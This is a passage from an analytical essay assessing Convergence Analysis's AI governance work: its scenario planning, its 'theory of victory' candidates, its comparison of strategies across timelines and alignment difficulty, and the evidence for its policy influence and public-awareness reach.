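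The argument has limits. Governments can act quickly in a crisis, and a proposal that is already worked out may be more useful then than in normal times. The earlier reply to short timelines also applies here: slow work can be worth doing if it would achieve a lot in the futures where there is time for it. Convergence itself seems to have been unsure that think tanks would soon become ineffective. It described its research on the problem as exploratory, and in the same review it asked donors to consider its larger growth plan, which included seven more researchers and enough money to last into January 2028.

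By December 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, so the premise of short timelines looks considerably stronger than it did when Convergence wrote the review. Policy research could still work, because legislators were still debating AI laws that a good report might influence.

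## The second theory: scenarios, policy recommendations and public awareness

Convergence Analysis based its second theory of change on three tasks: understanding the problem, describing concretely what people can do about it, and spreading that information widely and precisely. In the March 2024 announcement by Kristoffersson and Cheng, it gave each task its own programme: scenario research, governance recommendations and AI awareness.

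Convergence also promised a full report on the theory within three months. The report appears neither in LessWrong's list of Convergence's posts nor among the publications in the organisation's March 2025 review. The best substitute is *AI Clarity*, the scenario programme's research agenda, in which Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) explained how the parts of the theory should fit together.

Bullock and colleagues wanted to lower existential risk by improving decisions about AI. Convergence would study AI's technical and social effects, then inform decision-makers by building consensus among safety researchers, raising public awareness and advising governments. They hoped that researchers, policymakers and the public would agree more on the main issues, governments would adopt better policies, and funders would choose better projects.

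The second theory adds governments and the public, who were not among the intended users in 2019. This shortens the route from research to action, because an official can act on a policy report without waiting for a donor to fund further study. But the theory still relies on better information leading to better decisions, and agreement between researchers and the public helps only if their shared view is correct.

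Convergence considered the safe arrival of transformative AI a sociotechnical problem, which engineers could not solve without help from governing institutions and the public. This is plausible, because a technique that makes AI systems do what their developers intend does not make a rival company use it or stop someone from using an obedient system to seize power. But the argument supports governance work in general, and a small research group would still need to show that it can improve governance.

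Bullock and colleagues also recognized that their work could backfire. Careless developers might learn a faster route to advanced AI from a detailed scenario, and descriptions of what such AI could do might attract investment and intensify competition. They planned to withhold sensitive technical details and to change course if they saw signs of harm. Convergence had worried about information hazards since its early years, but its new aim of reaching as many people as possible made caution harder.

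### How scenario planning works

Scenario planning means comparing strategies across several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Corin Katzke argued for it in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a February 2024 post for Convergence Analysis. He argued that nobody had found a reliable way to predict AI. In a large survey, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the questions. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but transformative AI has no precedent. In one tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, debated existential risks for months without converging on the risk from AI.

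A scenario planner first chooses strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best. Two common parameters are timelines and the difficulty of alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The planner gives each parameter a few values and combines them into scenarios. Katzke's example combines three timelines (AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual) with three levels of alignment difficulty to make nine scenarios. The planner then tests each strategy in each scenario and looks for a strategy that does well in all the plausible scenarios.

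Combining the parameters matters because they interact. Most people who worry about AI would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but if alignment turned out to be easy, they might want the benefits sooner. A planner who looked only at timelines would miss this.

But the number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Katzke thought people could reason directly about four to six parameters at most. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield used five and got 486 combinations, so they assessed the law against each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues used 14, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They surveyed experts about each parameter and used a computational method to reduce the answers to four typical scenarios. Katzke warned that these scenarios were only as reliable as the expert forecasts used to produce them.

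A commenter disagreed, arguing that experts might disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, for instance, but largely agree about what would follow if it came early. Scenarios built on those shared views could then be more reliable than the experts' direct predictions. Katzke accepted this in principle, but pointed out that 14 parameters form 91 pairs, and that experts would have to agree on how the parameters in most of those pairs interact. His reply is weaker for small sets of scenarios, which Convergence mostly used. Katzke's April 2024 study of agency in AI, for example, has four scenarios, depending on whether AI systems become agents and seek power by default.

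In the same discussion, a commenter argued that the people best able to predict AI progress mostly work at the leading laboratories, and that much of what they know is a trade secret or dangerous to publish. An outside institute can still compare strategies, but it may choose the wrong parameters or overlook a plausible future.

Scenario planning doesn't remove the need for forecasts. Katzke expected most strategies to succeed in some scenarios and fail in others. If so, choosing a strategy requires judging which scenarios are more likely. He therefore recommended scenario planning partly as a way to find out which questions are worth forecasting. This benefit is modest but real, since a forecast that wouldn't change anyone's strategy has little practical use.

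### Theories of victory

Testing a strategy also requires a standard of success. Researchers had described many ways AI could cause a catastrophe but few ways humanity could durably avoid one. In June 2024, Convergence tried to correct this with *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*.

A theory of victory combines an endgame, a lasting state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, with a plausible strategy for reaching it. The endgame must also leave humanity free to choose its future, which rules out a safe but permanent dictatorship. The strategy must give people something to do, so hoping for a technical barrier to AI progress does not count. A theory of victory should also work across the plausible scenarios, though it may consist of different plans for different conditions.

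The standard is high because small risks accumulate. Katzke calculated that a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century, and he wanted the risk to keep falling. He agreed with a commenter that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were low enough for humanity to expect millions of years of safety.

Convergence discussed three candidates:

- Under a moratorium, countries would jointly prevent AI development beyond some threshold. This would require unusual international cooperation and tight control of computing power.
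- An "AI Leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that could enforce safety on everyone. A mistake in building it could be permanent.
- Defensive acceleration would favour protective uses of AI so that defence stays ahead of attack. Companies might have little incentive to do this, and it is hard to predict which technologies will help attackers.

It argued that clear goals would help people working on different threats avoid undermining one another, but it did not choose between the candidates, which are still rough. One commenter objected that a permanent moratorium would eventually have to cover personal computers, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous AI on less hardware. The commenter thought that controlling data centres might be enough for a pause of 10 or 20 years, but a pause of that length only buys time, so it isn't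 an endgame.

Convergence suggested that people who could not choose a theory of victory should prefer actions that help under several, such as raising public awareness and strengthening organisations that work on AI governance. The reasoning is sound, but the advice also favours Convergence's own public awareness programme.

### Comparing three strategies

Convergence came closest to carrying out the whole method in December 2024 with *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Sammy Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), which compared three broad plans. In Cooperative Development, several developers keep working on AI under regulation, and the more responsible ones use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads. The paper defines Strategic Advantage as the United States or an allied coalition taking effective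 control of its AI laboratories and speeding up development to establish a dominant position before its rivals. A Global Moratorium slows or pauses the most advanced development through international control of large training runs.

Convergence rated alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, existing training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, experimental techniques would work, such as tools for inspecting a model's internal processes. At levels 8 to 10, alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. Convergence classed timelines as short if they were under five years, medium from five to 20, and long beyond that.

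If transformative AI is four years away and alignment difficulty is at level 5, there is little time to build defences, and the incentive to race makes cooperation hard to sustain. A single government-backed project might still solve a problem of moderate difficulty, so the comparison tends to favour Strategic Advantage. If the difficulty rises to level 9, winning the race would mean building a system that nobody can control, and the moratorium becomes the only viable plan. But if transformative AI is several decades away, the comparison favours Cooperative Development even at level 9, because research and defences have time to mature.

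No plan is best in every scenario, so a government using the comparison would still have to estimate how hard alignment is and how long it has. Convergence Analysis had announced that it would recommend strategies that best reduce existential risk "across all plausible scenarios", but the advice in this comparison depends on the scenario.

The comparison also assumes that the decision-maker knows which scenario is true. A commenter objected that under uncertainty even a modest chance of hard alignment favours a moratorium, because uncontrolled AI would be so much worse than a delay. Suppose, for illustration, that success under Strategic Advantage is worth 100, a moratorium is worth 90 because it delays the benefits of AI, and catastrophe is worth 0. If hard alignment would make Strategic Advantage end in catastrophe, the moratorium is better whenever the chance of hard alignment is above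 10%.

A co-author conceded that a full treatment of uncertainty would probably favour the moratorium more, but warned that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, since careful developers would stop while others continued. If the moratorium in the example had a 50% chance of holding, and failure meant catastrophe, it would be worth 45. The chance of hard alignment would have to be above 55% for the moratorium to be the better choice. So the disagreement depends as much on whether a moratorium could work as on how hard alignment is.

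Martin and colleagues assumed that all three plans were possible, but thought the moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt. Some later researchers have disputed that view or tried to make a moratorium more practical. *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises a 2026 game-theoretic analysis in which, under certain conditions, countries would agree to a moratorium out of self-interest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The institute also published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which concluded that every path it considered carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except one in which countries build and then use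 the ability to halt dangerous AI. This was a much firmer conclusion than Convergence's.

Convergence soon took a firmer line on racing. About six weeks after the comparison, it published *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke co-wrote. The paper argued that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. It also argued that international cooperation was achievable. If the paper is right, the conditions that favour Strategic Advantage will rarely hold.

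Convergence says its scenario programme published more than 170 pages in 2024, across ten articles and reports, and set up a network of over 30 scenario researchers. It had planned to compile the programme's findings into two major technical reports that year, but neither appears in the review. The 171-page *Pathways to Short AI Timelines*, published in February 2025, may be a late version of one of them. It describes seven ways transformative AI could arrive by 2035, through more computing power or AI that helps to improve AI.

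### From policy report to policymaker

The governance programme could reach its users more directly, because officials could apply its assessments of particular proposals to decisions they already faced. Convergence Analysis reported more than 300 pages of this work in 2024. It claimed to have influenced three measures, but did not publish the consultation documents or identify the passages it had influenced.

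Convergence's survey of AI regulation in the United States, China and the European Union, published in May 2024, identified model registries as a neglected subject. These are official records of advanced AI models that developers would have to keep up to date. That October, Convergence published a detailed proposal, written with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, for designing, running and enforcing a registry. A registry would give governments the kind of basic information about AI that they already have about other risky industries.

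Convergence wrote that its advice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, "directly informed" a proposed reporting rule. The rule would have required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The claim is doubtful as worded, because the Bureau published the proposed rule in September 2024 and Convergence posted its registry report on 7 October. Convergence may have advised the Bureau earlier. But elsewhere in the review it wrote only that it had consulted "on" the proposed rule, which suggests that it commented on an existing text and so could have affected only the final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order under which the Bureau had proposed the rule.

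Convergence claimed in March 2025 that specific language from its recommendations went into the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It was still a draft at the time, and the final version appeared that July. About a thousand participants contributed to the drafting, so similar wording could have come from several of them. The code did at least go into use, which makes this potentially the most valuable of the three results. Confirming the claim would require comparing Convergence's submission with successive drafts.

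The third measure was a registry of AI chips. Training an advanced model takes large numbers of specialised chips, so a government that knows where the chips are can tell who is able to train one. Convergence posted its report on 12 April 2024, recommending that chips be registered at manufacture, traced and secured at the hardware level. It wrote that the work led to a joint proposal with researchers from three other policy institutes, which advanced to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that same month through Michael McCaul, then the committee's chairman. That was less than three weeks after the report was posted, so the collaboration probably began while Convergence was still writing it. The committee ultimately set the proposal aside. Convergence disclosed this, which makes its account more credible, but "advanced to" could mean anything from a formal bill to a document that staff read.

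There is better evidence that the right people read the research. According to Convergence, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, added the survey of regulation to its governance curriculum. Researchers at the US AI Safety Institute used *Soft Nationalization*, a report on how the American government might gradually take more control of AI laboratories. The consultation report for the AI Action Summit in Paris cited the registry proposal many times. These results don't show that anyone changed a policy.

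### Public awareness

The awareness programme was meant to work more slowly. Convergence believed that the public's lack of knowledge about AI limited support for safety work, and that people who understood the risks and possible remedies could make better decisions about their own futures and back sensible policies.

Its largest product was *Building a God*, DiCarlo's 352-page book on the history, benefits, risks and ethics of AI. DiCarlo also hosted 23 episodes of the podcast *All Thinks Considered*, whose guests included the philosopher Peter Singer, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several AI researchers. Convergence reported more than 184,000 views on TikTok, coverage in ten media outlets, two university courses and over 200 newsletter subscriptions.

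These figures measure reach. A TikTok view may last only a few seconds, and one person may be counted several times. Viewers may also have already agreed with the message, misunderstood it or soon forgotten it. There was roughly one newsletter subscription for every 900 views, and some subscribers surely came from elsewhere, so few viewers seem to have wanted to hear more from Convergence. To show that the material changed beliefs, Convergence could have surveyed people before and after they saw it and compared them with similar people who had not. It would then have needed evidence that the new beliefs lasted and affected actions such as voting or writing to a legislator.

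The courses and the book may have affected fewer people but more deeply, since someone who spends weeks on a subject is more likely to change their mind than someone who watches a clip. Convergence's review came out only two months after the book and gave no sales figures for it. Convergence also published no survey of the students.

### The economics of advanced AI

By 2025, Convergence was putting most emphasis on how people would earn a living once AI could do most work, a subject the 2024 announcement had barely mentioned. The change began in October 2024 with Threshold 2030, a Boston conference that Convergence organised with the Future of Life Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus.

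The conference applied scenario planning to economics. Convergence gave 25 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters three scenarios for how far AI might advance by 2030. The participants imagined life in each, drew causal models of the economic effects, and worked out which quantities forecasters should track. Cheng, Bullock, Deger Turan and Elliot McKernon, whom LessWrong lists as the authors, published a 200-page report on the results in February 2025. Convergence said that the conference had identified where the experts agreed and disagreed and had set new research priorities. The exercise could not establish what will happen to wages, but it could help the experts find gaps in one another's reasoning, which is closer to the purpose of scenario planning.

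The AGI Social Contract followed from this work. Convergence Analysis justified it by saying that nobody had concrete policies for the economy after AGI and no organisations were working on them. This claim was probably too strong, since the economist Anton Korinek had already published scenarios for an economy with AGI, and Katzke had used them in his own example a year earlier. Still, the field was small, and the subject could affect billions of people.

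The AGI Social Contract fits the second theory's method better than its goal. The project starts from scenarios and is meant to lead to policies, but the theory aims above all to steer AI away from existential catastrophe, which a fair distribution of income would not prevent by itself. Fairer distribution might help indirectly, for example if mass unemployment would otherwise destabilize governments or leave a few companies with most of the power. Convergence had promised a "flourishing" future as well as a safe one, and the project belongs more naturally to the flourishing part of its mission.
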